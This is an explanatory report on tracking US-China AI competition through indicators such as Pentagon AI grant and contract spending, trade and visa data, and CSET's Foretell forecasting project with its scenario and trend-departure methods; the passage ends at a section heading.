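# Using Pentagon AI Spending, Trade and Other Observable Indicators to Track US-China AI Competition

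## Indicators, scenarios and the stages of defense spending

The United States and China are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), to sell it and to equip their armed forces with it. How hard they are competing and which of them is ahead matter for American policies such as export controls, visa rules for foreign engineers and the size of the defense budget. Analysts can't observe either directly, so they track indicators, or metrics, which are numbers from named sources that stand in for what they can't observe. Examples include the money that the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) commits to AI research and the value of goods traded between the two countries.

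Which country is ahead depends on how much weight each part of the competition is given. One country may have the better models while the other puts AI into more factories or drones. Some of the facts are also secret, because companies do not release everything they build and armed forces classify much of what they do. The intensity of the competition is even harder to measure, because it depends on intentions and mutual suspicion as well as actions. In *Future Indices*, a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) call this gap between what people can measure and what they want to measure the problem of measurement.

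Policymakers care about what the world will broadly look like in several years, but forecasters do best on narrow questions about the near future. CSET's *Introducing Foretell* (2020), which launched a public forecasting project, connects the two using scenarios, predictors and indicators. A scenario is a picture of how some part of the world might look in three to seven years, such as a new cold war between the United States and China. A predictor is a trend one would expect to see on the way there, such as rising US-China tensions. An indicator, such as total trade between the two countries by a given date, measures the predictor over the next three to 18 months. CSET recommended several indicators for each predictor because no single one captures it fully.

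### Four things an indicator may measure

Indicators of the AI competition fall into four kinds, and it is easy to mistake one for another.

Some indicators measure effort, nearly always by counting the money in research grants, contracts and budget requests. Public spending is documented, so effort is comparatively easy to track. But money is only an input, and two programs that cost the same can have very different results, with one producing a working system and the other an unread report.

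Capability indicators measure what a country's AI can do and the hardware it has to run on. They include models' test scores and the number and quality of advanced chips. These indicators come closest to what most people mean by being ahead, but they are a poor guide to what either government intends.

Page and colleagues tracked political tension using US-China trade, Chinese recipients of O visas (for people of extraordinary ability), unfavorable opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace. None of these indicators is specific to AI, and each is affected by things other than political tension. For example, a pandemic or a recession can cut trade and travel even between countries on excellent terms.

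Finally, military use covers whether armed forces have AI in service and what they do with it. This category has the least public evidence. A research contract is an early step toward a fielded weapon, and even a purchase does not show that anyone uses what was bought.

The four need not move together. A government may raise spending because it believes it has fallen behind, in which case more effort coincides with less capability, at least for a while.

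### What makes an indicator useful

An indicator needs a fixed definition, and "AI spending" does not have one. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI research* (2021), a forecasting question from January 2021, shows the choices a definition requires, each of which affects the total. It covered research contracts in the second half of 2021. A contract counted as AI if Bloomberg Government, a commercial data vendor, had placed it in its "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" market, and as research if it carried a research and development product code. The question used calendar years, although the government budgets by fiscal year.

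Official statistics have the same problem with broader categories. The Pentagon's account for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) held $148.1 billion in 2024. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Department of Defense, total obligational authority for research, development, test, and evaluation* counts only $96.7 billion of that, about two thirds, as research and development.

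The source must also be dependable. The 2021 question's administrators voided it after they lost access to the Bloomberg Government data. Government databases are less likely to become available only by subscription, but the Federal Procurement Data System's *DoD Data Availability* warns that corrections can alter figures for past years, which is a good reason to keep a dated copy of any series. The DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, gave a "moderate" quality rating to the data that the department sent to USAspending.gov, the government's spending website, for the last quarter of fiscal 2020, and concluded that users could not fully rely on them. The weakest field for identifying AI spending is probably the description of each award. According to *About the Data* (2025), the website's guide, some descriptions consist of administrative codes or lack meaningful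 information.

The 2021 question covered a period ending on December 31 but was not due to be settled until April 1, 2022, at the earliest, because Pentagon contract data can take up to 90 days to become public. That delay does little harm to a forecast about the next five years, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants early warning of a change.

An indicator helps an analyst choose between scenarios only if it would look different under each, however well defined, reliable and prompt it is. *Future Indices* set out three scenarios for 2025, two with rising US-China tensions and one with falling tensions, and treated growing Pentagon investment in AI research as a predictor of both tense scenarios. Suppose, with invented figures, that this investment had an 80 percent chance of growing under either tense scenario and a 20 percent chance under the calm one. An analyst who thought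 all three equally likely before seeing investment grow should then give each tense scenario a probability of about 44 percent and the calm one about 11 percent. Growth is four times as probable under either tense scenario as under the calm one, which is a likelihood ratio of four. The ratio between the two tense scenarios is one, so the growth doesn't help the analyst tell which of them is coming. To distinguish those two, Page and colleagues looked to other data, including commercial investment in AI.

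### From budget request to payment

American defense money passes through five stages between proposal and payment, and people call the figure at any stage "spending". For example, the Pentagon might want $100 million to develop software that finds ships in satellite images, starting in fiscal 2028. The federal fiscal year is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2028 begins on October 1, 2027. The program's figures might run as follows.

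| Stage | What happens | Program's figure | Where the public can see it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget request | The president asks Congress for money | $100 million | The R-1, the Pentagon's list of RDT&E programs |
| Authorization | Congress approves the program and an amount, but supplies no money | $120 million | National Defense Authorization Act and its funding tables |
| Appropriation | Congress supplies money | $80 million | Defense appropriations act and the explanatory statement |
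| Obligation | The Pentagon signs contracts and awards grants | $70 million | Federal Procurement Data System (contracts); USAspending.gov (contracts and grants) |
| Outlay | The government pays | $25 million by the end of the first year | USAspending.gov |

The request is due in early February but is often late. The latest list, the Department of War's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2026), is dated April 2026. The R-1 lists funding by line, so the ship-finding software appears in it at $100 million only if it has its own line rather than being one project within a broader line.

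The armed services committees of the House and Senate then write the authorization act. In this example, they like the program and raise its amount to $120 million. Such changes are routine. For fiscal 2027, the House proposed authorizing $1.7 billion more than the Pentagon had requested for selected weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the nonpartisan research staff of Congress. A headline could truthfully report that Congress had authorized $120 million, but the Pentagon could not spend any of it because the act provides no budget authority, the legal power to commit federal funds. The act is still worth watching because the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the process calls it a fairly reliable indicator of how Congress feels about later appropriations for particular programs.

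Budget authority comes from a separate law, which the appropriations committees draft. The committees have their own views and spending ceiling, and they give the program $80 million. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on appropriations notes that the Senate may need 60 of its 100 votes to close debate on such a bill, so the majority party usually cannot pass one alone.

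It also tends to be late. In all but four of the last 49 fiscal years, the Pentagon has had to operate for a time under a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that generally keeps money flowing at the previous year's rate, according to *Defense Budget* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In mid-November 2026, six weeks into fiscal 2027, Congress had yet to complete the defense bill and faced a shutdown deadline of December 11, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Urges Senate To Move ‘Immediately’ On $350 Billion Defense Reconciliation Bill*. New AI programs cannot start under a continuing resolution. From fiscal 2011 to 2025, the stopgaps averaged about 123 days a year in total. After a delay of that length, the ship-finding program could not begin until February 2028, a year after the Pentagon asked for it. The Government Accountability Office also found that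 long stopgaps slow the Pentagon's research and procurement commitments early in the year and speed them up later, so low contract figures in autumn may reflect only a late budget.

The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, defines an obligation as a legally binding commitment. Suppose that on May 1, 2028 the Pentagon signs a $60 million contract with a software company and awards $10 million in grants to universities. It can commit the remaining $10 million later because research money stays available for more than one year, but the money lapses if the Pentagon never commits it. The Pentagon must enter the grants in the government's reporting system within two weeks, and they must appear on USAspending.gov the next day, so by May 16. The contract stays out of public view until July 30 because the Pentagon's procurement guidance, *PGI 204.604 Responsibilities*,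 imposes a 90-day delay to reduce risk to military operations. For about ten weeks, someone adding up awards would find only the $10 million in grants and might conclude that the program was academic. The site's totals for whole accounts do not have this delay, but they do not identify the company.

The Pentagon then pays contractors as the work proceeds, often over several years, and this stage has the poorest historical data. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, which uses figures from fiscal 2017, found no public database that tracked the Pentagon's contract outlays as comprehensively as its obligations. Agencies have had to report outlays for each award since fiscal 2022, but *About the Data* warns that earlier figures may be incomplete.

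Comparing figures from different stages is an easy mistake and can create a false trend. If the Pentagon again requested $100 million next year, and an analyst compared that request with this year's $70 million in obligations, the program would seem to have grown by 43 percent.

### Which money a total includes

Even at a single stage, totals depend on whether they count contracts, grants or both. A contract buys something for the government, while a grant provides financial assistance, in this field usually to a university for research. Universities received nearly half of the Pentagon's basic research money in fiscal 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on RDT&E. A series of AI grants is therefore weighted toward early academic work, while contracts range from laboratory studies to finished systems.

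Neither series records everyone who does the work. A start-up that works under a large contractor appears only in the separate data on subcontracts, which contractors report. Duplicate entries in those data sometimes made subcontracts add up to more than the contract they came from. New controls introduced in March 2025 should prevent this in later records.

RDT&E pays for developing a technology, and procurement pays for buying it in quantity. Within RDT&E, the Pentagon calls basic research, applied research and advanced technology development its science and technology budget. That budget was only about 15 percent of the main RDT&E appropriation in fiscal 2024. Most of the rest goes to prototypes, testing and systems closer to service.

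The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on procurement explains that a major program typically moves into procurement after a formal approval called Milestone C. A fall in AI research money can therefore mean that a program has succeeded and moved to another account. Procurement funding is also more uneven from year to year than research funding, because Congress normally funds the full cost of an item in one year even if the work takes several, and the Pentagon then has three years to commit most of the money. Some AI spending may be in neither account, because the Pentagon pays for many services as running expenses elsewhere in its budget, and a subscription to a commercial model could well be one of them.

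Budget documents separate RDT&E from procurement but combine grants and contracts, while the award data do the reverse, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's question page. An analyst who wants to follow AI research from request to obligation therefore has to match the two sources by hand, using product codes and descriptions.

The last distinction, between discretionary and mandatory money, is newer to defense. Almost all defense money has been discretionary, meaning that Congress supplies it in the yearly appropriations acts. Reconciliation, a separate procedure that lets the Senate pass certain budget laws by simple majority, can supply mandatory money outside those acts. Republicans used it in the fiscal 2026 budget cycle to add roughly $150 billion for defense, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. That law did not sort its money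 under the usual account titles, so the Congressional Research Service left the money out of its table of procurement funding. Any data series that relies on those titles will also omit it.

For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon requested $350 billion of its $1,450 billion as mandatory funding, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). Senate appropriators have since proposed providing nearly $69 billion of that through the annual appropriations bill instead, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes as more stable and predictable. A chart of discretionary funding alone would make this shift look like a $69 billion increase in planned spending. Congress may never provide the rest. In early December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that a large defense reconciliation bill was probably no longer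 viable and spoke of finding "different vehicles", according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The Pentagon's published request still includes the full $350 billion.

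## A 2020 forecasting project that linked three scenarios to measurable data

CSET opened its forecasting project, Foretell, to the public in June 2020. The pandemic had cast doubt on expectations about trade, travel and US-China relations, and experts were predicting outcomes ranging from a new cold war to a weakened Chinese leadership. Cultivate Labs, a software company, ran the website. By October about 1,000 people had registered, mainly graduate students in relevant fields. CSET used their forecasts of trade, visas and Pentagon AI spending to judge which of three scenarios for 2025 was becoming more likely.

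### Questions precise enough to score

From 2010 to 2014, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a tournament to find the most accurate way of forecasting geopolitical events. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania led a team called the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers, trained them to forecast and combined their answers. The team won every year, according to *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement* (Page, 2021).

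A forecasting tournament can only score questions whose answers nobody can dispute. It can't score "Will the United States and China enter a cold war?" because two people could watch the same events and disagree about the answer. It can score "Will US-China trade in goods exceed $560 billion in 2021, according to the Census Bureau?", but a policymaker learns little from the answer alone. Page and colleagues quote Tetlock, Mellers and J. Peter Scoblic, who wrote that the precision needed to settle a question "precludes asking 'big' questions". In *Collaborative Intelligence*, the Federation of American Scientists later made a similar complaint that the organizers of IARPA's tournaments favored questions that were easy to write and settle over ones that mattered for policy.

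Tetlock's remedy was to ask short-term questions in clusters. Each question would be narrow enough to score, and together the answers would make one side of a large debate look more plausible. Foretell used a simplified version of this idea.

### Three pictures of 2025

CSET needed large questions to start from. *Three Possible 2025 Worlds that Should Inform Policy Today* (Aiken and Page, 2020) uses two uncertainties, the level of US-China tensions and the fortunes of the AI industry, each of which could turn out high or low. It develops three of the four resulting combinations.

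| | US-China tensions high | US-China tensions low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI industry booms | Tense Economic-Security Balance | Virtually Integrated |
| AI industry declines | Domestic & Securitized | Left out |

In the Domestic & Securitized scenario, the world economy worsens through 2021 and does not recover. The United States and China clash in the South China Sea and cut nearly all their economic ties. Only large technology companies have the resources to get through the slump. Private money for start-ups and speculative AI research dries up while defense funding grows. AI research becomes more secretive, partly because defense grants restrict publication.

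In Virtually Integrated, the calm scenario, the economy rebounds, and both countries' interest in trade and stability outweighs their disputes. Technology companies that began hiring remote workers during the pandemic keep doing so and end up with global workforces. The pandemic has also made the public familiar with automation, and the resulting demand leads to a surge in private investment in AI.

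The "Tense Economic-Security Balance" scenario has the same investment boom, but with clashes in the South China Sea and rising defense budgets in both countries. Technology companies want foreign engineers and free trade, while the government worries about technology leaks and supply chain security. Balancing these economic and security interests becomes the defining issue in American politics. The Pentagon and the companies are increasingly at odds, because the companies control the AI that the armed forces want and feel strong enough to resist restrictions on hiring and trade.

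The three scenarios call for different policies. Export controls, for instance, have a different role when AI companies' staff are spread around the world. A government can choose policies that would work tolerably in all three scenarios, but they would work less well than policies designed for the one that occurs. This compromise becomes less worthwhile as one scenario becomes more likely than the others.

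CSET gave two different reasons for leaving out the fourth combination. In June, Aiken and Page wrote that its most likely cause would be an "AI winter", meaning a slump in AI, and that AI would then matter less to security. In October, CSET said that after consulting experts it considered the combination unlikely. Only the second reason justifies ignoring the case when estimating odds, because the first concerns its relevance rather than its probability. Dividing 100 percent among the three named scenarios gives the fourth a probability of zero.

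### From scenario to forecast

CSET's method had five steps, which the predictor "increasing US-China tensions" can illustrate.

Aiken and Page first listed the predictors of each scenario. Domestic & Securitized had seven, including rising tensions, growing Pentagon investment in AI research, falling commercial investment and less migration of skilled workers. Tense Economic-Security Balance had eight, but they had no indicator to propose for three of them and asked readers for suggestions. One of the three, growing public interest in automation, was also a predictor of Virtually Integrated. The other two, growing disputes over research openness and growing disputes over skilled migration and supply chains, were predictors only of Tense Economic-Security Balance, so they could have helped to distinguish it from the other scenarios if CSET had been able to measure them.

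The second step was to find indicators for each predictor. For tensions, these were trade, visas, public opinion and airspace incursions. The visa indicator shows how much the exact definition matters. The United States issued 1,758 O visas to Chinese citizens in fiscal 2019 and 688 in fiscal 2020, a fall of about 60 percent. But O visas for all nationalities fell by about 50 percent, presumably in large part because of the pandemic. Page (2020), in *Forecasting the Election's Effect on "Extraordinary" Chinese Talent in the United States*, therefore asked the crowd to forecast the Chinese share of the total, which had fallen from 5.5 to 4.3 percent. Using the share removes most of the pandemic's effect, but not all of it if travel was harder from China than from elsewhere.

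In the third step, CSET collected each indicator's past values, showed them to the forecasters and asked them to forecast future ones. Forecasters usually spread their probabilities over several bands. For trade in 2021, the crowd's last forecast gave a 3 percent chance to a total below $400 billion, 14 percent to $400-480 billion, 46 percent to $480-560 billion, 28 percent to $560-640 billion and 9 percent to anything higher. An analyst can turn such a forecast into one number by multiplying the midpoint of each band by its probability and adding the results. Using $360 billion and $680 billion as the midpoints of the two open-ended bands gives about $541 billion.

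CSET also made a historical projection, the value the indicator would take if its past trend continued. It used exponential smoothing, which estimates the current level and trend from past values, giving the most weight to recent ones, and extends the trend forward. This method also produces a 95 percent confidence interval, the range that should contain the actual value 95 times in 100 if the indicator keeps behaving as it has. The fourth step was to compare the crowd's forecast with this projection, and the fifth was to put the results for different indicators on one scale and combine them.

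### Calculating a trend departure

The trend departure is the gap between the crowd's forecast and the projection. Page and colleagues describe it as a surprise factor, a sign that analysts should reconsider their assumptions. Once the actual value is known, analysts can use it in place of the forecast to measure how surprising the outcome was.

A gap of $100 billion would be startling for an indicator that barely moves and ordinary for one that jumps around. CSET therefore divided the gap by the size of the projection's confidence interval:

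trend departure = (forecast or actual value − projection) ÷ size of the 95 percent confidence interval

The brief applied this to trade twice, using the actual figure for 2019 and the crowd's forecast for 2021.

| | 2019, actual | 2021, crowd forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projection | $669 billion | $647 billion |
| Actual or forecast value | $560 billion | $505 billion |
| Shortfall | $109 billion | $142 billion |
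| Size of confidence interval | $71 billion | $156 billion |
| Trend departure | 1.5 | 0.9 |

The formula gives negative numbers here, but the brief drops the minus sign because it treats lower trade as a sign of greater tension. The 2021 shortfall is larger in dollars but scores lower because the 2019 slump had by then entered the historical data and more than doubled the interval. With the old interval of $71 billion, the 2021 shortfall would have scored 2.0. This is a reasonable way to treat a volatile series, but it makes the measure less sensitive after a shock. If relations break down and stay bad, later bad years will register less strongly than the first.

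A trend departure also doesn't show whether an indicator is rising or falling. An indicator that grows quickly but no faster than before scores zero, while one that stays flat can score well above zero. In early November 2020, the crowd expected the share of Americans with an unfavorable view of China to stay at about 73 percent through 2021, according to CSET. The brief had given public opinion a departure of 0.5 toward greater tension. The share had mostly been between 40 and 47 percent from 2005 to 2018, so a projection based on past data would be lower than the new level.

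To score the predictor as a whole, Page and colleagues averaged its four indicators. Trade scored 0.9, visas 1.1, public opinion 0.5 and airspace incursions 0:

(0.9 + 1.1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.625, or about 0.6

They also showed what would happen if an analyst considered trade especially important and the incursions unimportant. With a weight of 50 percent for trade, 10 percent for incursions and 20 percent for each of the others, the result is

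(0.5 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 1.1) + (0.2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 0) = 0.77, or about 0.8

Both sets of weights depend on judgment. The simple average gives Japanese airspace the same weight as all US-China trade in measuring US-China relations, which few analysts would defend.

### How surprising is a departure of 0.9?

The answer depends on whether CSET used the "size" of a confidence interval to mean its full width, from the lower bound to the upper, or half of that, from the projection to either bound. CSET's written descriptions do not specify which.

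If $156 billion is half the width of the expected range for trade in 2021, the range ran from $491 billion to $803 billion, and the crowd's forecast of $505 billion was just inside it. If $156 billion is the full width, the range ran only from $569 billion to $725 billion, and the forecast was far outside. If errors are normally distributed, a departure of 0.9 or more in either direction would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time in the first case and about once in 2,800 times in the second.

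Some evidence suggests that CSET divided by half the width. Page and colleagues made their projections with what they call the "AAA ETS" algorithm, and Microsoft's Excel help page *FORECAST.ETS function* uses nearly the same name for the spreadsheet program's built-in method. Excel's companion function for confidence intervals returns half the width, according to Microsoft's *FORECAST.ETS.CONFINT function*. If CSET used Excel and divided by that output, a departure of exactly 1 lies on the edge of the expected range.

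This reading would also fit the labels that CSET introduced in March 2021. CSET called a departure "large" above 1, "moderate" between 0.3 and 1, and no departure below 0.3, and acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary. A "large" departure would then be one outside the interval, which is a natural place to draw the line. But "moderate" would be a weak label, because more than half of all results would reach 0.3 by chance if nothing had changed, compared with about a quarter on the full-width reading.

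None of this is conclusive, and "size" in ordinary English suggests the full width. Anyone reusing CSET's numbers would need to check how its model, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, calculates the interval. Page and colleagues argued that such technical choices hardly matter because the method looks only for big changes. That is true for trade in 2019, which was outside the expected range on either reading, but not for the 2021 forecast.

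### The result in October 2020

The brief combined 11 indicators into five predictors. A positive number in the table means the crowd expected more of the trend in the first column than the historical projection implied.

| Predictor | Trend departure | Domestic & Securitized | Virtually Integrated | Tense Economic-Security Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Increasing US-China tensions | 0.6 | For | Against | For |
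| Increasing Pentagon investment in AI research | 0.2 | For | Against | For |
| Increasing commercial investment in AI research | 0.2 | Against | For | For |
| Increasing migration of skilled workers | −0.3 | For | Against | Not a predictor |
| Increasing remote work in technology | 5.2 | Against | For | Not a predictor |

Page and colleagues concluded that the two tense scenarios were the most likely, and about equally so. The crowd expected both tensions and Pentagon investment to exceed their past trends, which was evidence against Virtually Integrated. Commercial investment slightly favored Tense Economic-Security Balance over Domestic & Securitized. CSET planned more questions on globalization and on friction between the Pentagon and industry to help determine which of the two was more likely.

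The evidence on tensions was fairly strong, at least for trade and visas, but the evidence on Pentagon investment was weaker. The 0.2 for Pentagon investment was the average of 0.4 for research contracts and zero for grants, and it does not count as a departure under the boundaries that CSET adopted five months later. Neither does the 0.2 for commercial investment, which was the brief's main reason for preferring one tense scenario to the other.

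By far the largest number in the table pointed the other way. The share of software engineering jobs open to remote workers was heading for a departure of 5.2, which supported Virtually Integrated and counted against Domestic & Securitized. The brief's conclusion gave this no special weight, which is defensible because the pandemic was an obvious cause of remote work unrelated to US-China relations. But the pandemic also affected trade, so an analyst who discounts the remote-work data should consider discounting the trade data too.

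Page and colleagues did not turn the table into a single score for each scenario. They wrote that they had too few indicators and predictors, so a second round of averaging would magnify the errors in choosing and weighting them without adding insight. Even with more data, such a score would not be a probability, because it does not account for likelihood ratios.

They also noted that the method assumes forecasters answer in good faith, and that someone who wanted a particular policy could try to skew the forecasts to support it. Foretell was still a proof of concept and would need many more indicators and forecasters to realize its potential. In the meantime, they thought it could help analysts who disagree identify the specific fact in dispute, and could provide a warning when several indicators depart from their usual trends at the same time.

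### Checking the crowd against the projections

By March 2021, the outcomes of 16 of Foretell's indicator questions were known, and CSET checked whether the crowd had forecast them more accurately than the historical projections had. Its worked example was trade in 2020. The projection was $635 billion with an interval of $151 billion, the crowd's average forecast was $510 billion, and the actual figure was $560 billion. The crowd correctly forecast that trade would fall below the projection but overestimated the shortfall. Divided by the interval, the actual departure from the projection was −0.5, and the crowd had forecast −0.8. The crowd's error was therefore 0.3, compared with 0.5 for the projection, which amounts to a forecast of no departure.

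The crowd's average error across all 16 indicators was 0.34. CSET gives the projections' average error as 0.56 in one place and 0.55 in another. The crowd did better than the projections on eight indicators and worse on three. The other five were ties, which CSET defined as a difference of less than 0.1. Four of the crowd's biggest misses involved Pentagon spending and facial recognition. The crowd expected Pentagon spending on AI contracts and on AI grants to be well above the projections, but both were below. It also expected funding for facial recognition companies and negative news coverage of the technology to stay on trend, but both fell well short.

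A second version of the results, also by CSET and kept in the forecasting platform's archive, gives average errors of 0.28 for the crowd and 0.54 for the projections, with nine wins, two losses and five ties. The most likely reason for the difference is the question on Pentagon AI research contracts. The platform settled it at between $400 million and $500 million on April 26, 2021, a month after the original post, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's archive. In the second version, contracts are above the projection and are no longer among the crowd's big misses. If that is the explanation, one revised figure cut the crowd's average error by nearly a fifth, because the average covers only 16 questions.

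The average also depends heavily on a few indicators. In the archive's version, about two thirds of the crowd's total advantage comes from three indicators, which track remote jobs, visas for Chinese citizens, and news articles about privacy and security. On the other 13, the crowd still did better, but by a much smaller margin, with an average error of roughly 0.25 compared with 0.35 for the projections.

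CSET advised caution because the sample was small and the forecasts covered periods of different lengths. Some questions had also stayed open during the period being forecast, so late forecasters might have seen part of the answer. CSET recalculated the most doubtful cases using earlier forecasts, found no material difference, and said it would close future questions before the forecast period began.

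The projections were also easy to beat in 2020, because they extended past trends by formula while every forecaster knew there was a pandemic. Page and colleagues had planned a harder test, comparing the crowd with subject-matter experts. On trade, the crowd did worse than the formula. Total trade in 2021 was more than $640 billion, an outcome to which the crowd had given only a 9 percent chance, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will total U.S. trade volume with China* (2020). The brief's projection of $647 billion was therefore much closer than the crowd's forecast of $505 billion, and the departure of 0.9 that had helped to signal rising tensions never happened.

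### From Foretell to a read-only archive

CSET changed its measure within a year. In *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?*, Page and Aiken (2021) expressed forecasts as percentiles. A forecast at the 90th percentile is higher than 90 percent of the values expected from the historical trend. They called forecasts between the 35th and 65th percentiles "on trend", those between the 10th and 35th "below" trend, those between the 65th and 90th "above" trend, and anything further out "much below" or "much above". Percentiles show directly how unusual a forecast is, so the width of the interval no longer causes confusion.

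CSET also changed who chose the questions. Page had come to think that breaking a big question into small ones is useless to policymakers if the small ones don't match how they think about it. CSET therefore interviewed 17 people from the Pentagon, industry and academia about what would change the relationship, and built its questions from their answers.

In January 2022, Foretell became part of a larger program, Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk (INFER). The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security ran it with Cultivate Labs, using a grant from the foundation Open Philanthropy. US government policymakers were to define the questions, according to *Foretell Now Part of INFER Program Supporting U.S. Government Policymaking* (Russell, 2022). The policy research organization RAND took over in 2024 and renamed the program the RAND Forecasting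 Initiative. In May 2025, RAND still said it aimed to make the program the world's leading crowd forecasting enterprise on policy questions (RAND, 2025).

RAND has since ended the program and shut down the platform. According to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's permanent, read-only archive, 3,433 people made 200,901 forecasts on the platform. The archive covers the 298 questions that the program scored, out of 409 published, and shows each question's outcome and the crowd's probabilities. It does not show individual forecasts, and for some questions, including the one on Pentagon AI contracts in 2020, it has only the crowd's final forecast.

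## Pentagon AI grants and research contracts

CSET measured Pentagon investment in AI research with two series, one for grants and one for research contracts. The contracts figure for the second half of 2020 rose by at least 30 percent after Foretell first published it, and neither series has a settled figure for 2021, even though both count money already committed and so should be more reliable than budget requests or opinion polls. Other researchers have since counted Pentagon AI contracts in other ways, and their largest total is several times their smallest.

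### What counted as an AI grant or contract

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2020) used grant data from Dimensions, a commercial research database. It counted a grant as AI if the abstract mentioned "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning".

This rule is easy to apply, but it counts the whole grant when an abstract mentions either phrase in passing, and it misses AI research described in other terms. If the Navy gives a chemist $900,000 to study how ship paint corrodes, and the last line of the abstract says that a student will sort the photographs using machine learning, the full $900,000 counts as AI. A $900,000 grant to an engineer to teach underwater drones to recognize mines would not count at all if the abstract mentioned only "deep neural networks".

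Sorting grants by subject avoids some of these errors. *Spurring Science* (Schoeberl and Dohmen 2023), a CSET study of federal grants, identified AI grants as those that Dimensions assigns to the research field "Artificial Intelligence and Image Processing". That field would probably include the drone grant, but it could also include image processing that involves no AI. Schoeberl and Dohmen checked a random sample of 200 grants by hand and judged the labels reliable enough for their analysis.

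CSET counted contracts that Bloomberg Government placed in its AI market and that had the government's research and development code. Bloomberg Government could place a contract in several markets, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative, so AI did not have to be its main subject. For example, a $40 million research contract for a patrol aircraft might include $2 million of AI for the sensors. If Bloomberg Government listed it under both aviation and AI, all $40 million would count. The count could also easily miss an AI project listed only under another market, such as cybersecurity.

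The research code excludes finished products. If the Pentagon spent $40 million on existing software that uses AI to schedule aircraft repairs, the series would not count it. CSET chose this deliberately because it wanted to measure research. The market research firm Deltek found that research and development made up 60 percent of federal AI contract obligations from fiscal 2020 to 2022, according to ExecutiveGov (2023). A research-only series for the whole government would have left out the other 40 percent.

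### Two apparent misses in 2020

Foretell asked its forecasters how much the Pentagon would spend on each from July to December 2020.

| | Crowd's average forecast | First recorded figure | Answer in the archive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI grants | $94.6 million | $41.3 million | $41 million |
| AI research contracts | $441 million | $302.8 million | $400-500 million |

At first, both forecasts looked far too high. Foretell's staff called the contracts forecast the crowd's biggest miss to date, noting that contracts had totaled $490.5 million in the first half of the year. Based on that figure alone, Pentagon AI research contracts appeared to have fallen by 38 percent in six months, which would have been evidence for Virtually Integrated, the calm scenario.

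The platform later resolved the question to the $400-500 million band. The crowd had given that band a 35 percent probability, the highest of any band, so its supposed biggest miss was a reasonably good forecast.

The archive contains no explanation for the change, but late-reported contracts are the most likely cause, and the dates fit. Pentagon contract data is published after a 90-day delay, so a contract signed on December 31, 2020 would have become public on March 31, 2021. The whole period should therefore have been visible by April 26, when the platform settled the question. The lower figure appeared on the page of a follow-up question that opened on January 14. If it dates from about then, it could not have included contracts signed after mid-October, about 41 percent of the half-year. The later answer implies that the lower figure was missing between 24 and 39 percent of the final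 total. A share somewhat below 41 percent is about what one would expect, since agencies often sign a burst of contracts before the fiscal year ends in September.

An early version of the follow-up question's page repeated the $302.8 million figure and the remark about the biggest miss. The version the RAND Forecasting Initiative kept omits both and mentions the reporting delay instead.

In the revised version, CSET gives contracts an actual trend departure of 0.4, compared with the crowd's forecast of 0.5. The crowd's dollar forecast averaged $441 million, so the final figure was probably between $400 million and $441 million. That would cut the crowd's error from $138 million to at most $41 million, a reduction of at least 70 percent. The delay may not explain the whole reduction, because Bloomberg Government may also have reclassified some contracts and agencies sometimes correct old records.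 By the corrected figure, contracts fell 10 to 18 percent from the first half of the year.

The forecast for grants still looks poor, but forecasters had little data to work with. In June 2020, Dimensions showed only $7.1 million in Pentagon AI grants for the year, with data through May 27. At that pace, the second half of the year would have added about $9 million. The crowd forecast more than ten times as much, presumably because many forecasters thought the database was incomplete or that most grants came later in the year. They were right to expect more than $9 million, but their forecast was too high.

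### Why the 2021 questions had no answer

Foretell asked the same two questions about the second half of 2021. The crowd's forecasts, using the midpoint of each band, averaged roughly $90 million for grants and $450 million for contracts. Forecasters had therefore not adjusted much to the low figures for 2020, and for contracts, at least, they were right to be skeptical of those figures.

Administrators voided the question on contracts because they had lost access to Bloomberg Government's contract data. They also voided the question on grants, for which the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *How much will the U.S. Department of Defense spend on AI grants* (2021) gives the reason as "back-filled data", meaning that the vendor had added older grants to the database.

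Back-filling can make a good forecast look bad. Suppose a chart shows $40 million in grants for late 2020, and a forecaster who expects 25 percent growth predicts $50 million for late 2021. The vendor then adds $60 million in missing grants from late 2020, raising that period's total to $100 million. If grants do grow by 25 percent, the late 2021 total will be $125 million, and the forecaster will score badly despite having predicted the growth rate correctly.

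The $41 million recorded for 2020 may have the same defect. If Dimensions later added grants from that half-year, the crowd's forecast error was smaller than it appeared, as it was with contracts. The archive can't be used to check this because it still has the original answer. The 2021 page also gives the wrong end date for the earlier period, September 30 instead of December 31, so readers could mistake the $41 million for a three-month total.

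An analyst who needs early readings can still get a fair trend by comparing figures of the same age. In January 2027, for example, the total for late 2026 will leave out most contracts signed since October. The analyst can compare it with the total for late 2025 as it stood in January 2026, which had the same gap, rather than with the 2025 figure as updated since then. This only works if the analyst saved a copy of the earlier total at the time.

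### Contract ceilings and money obligated

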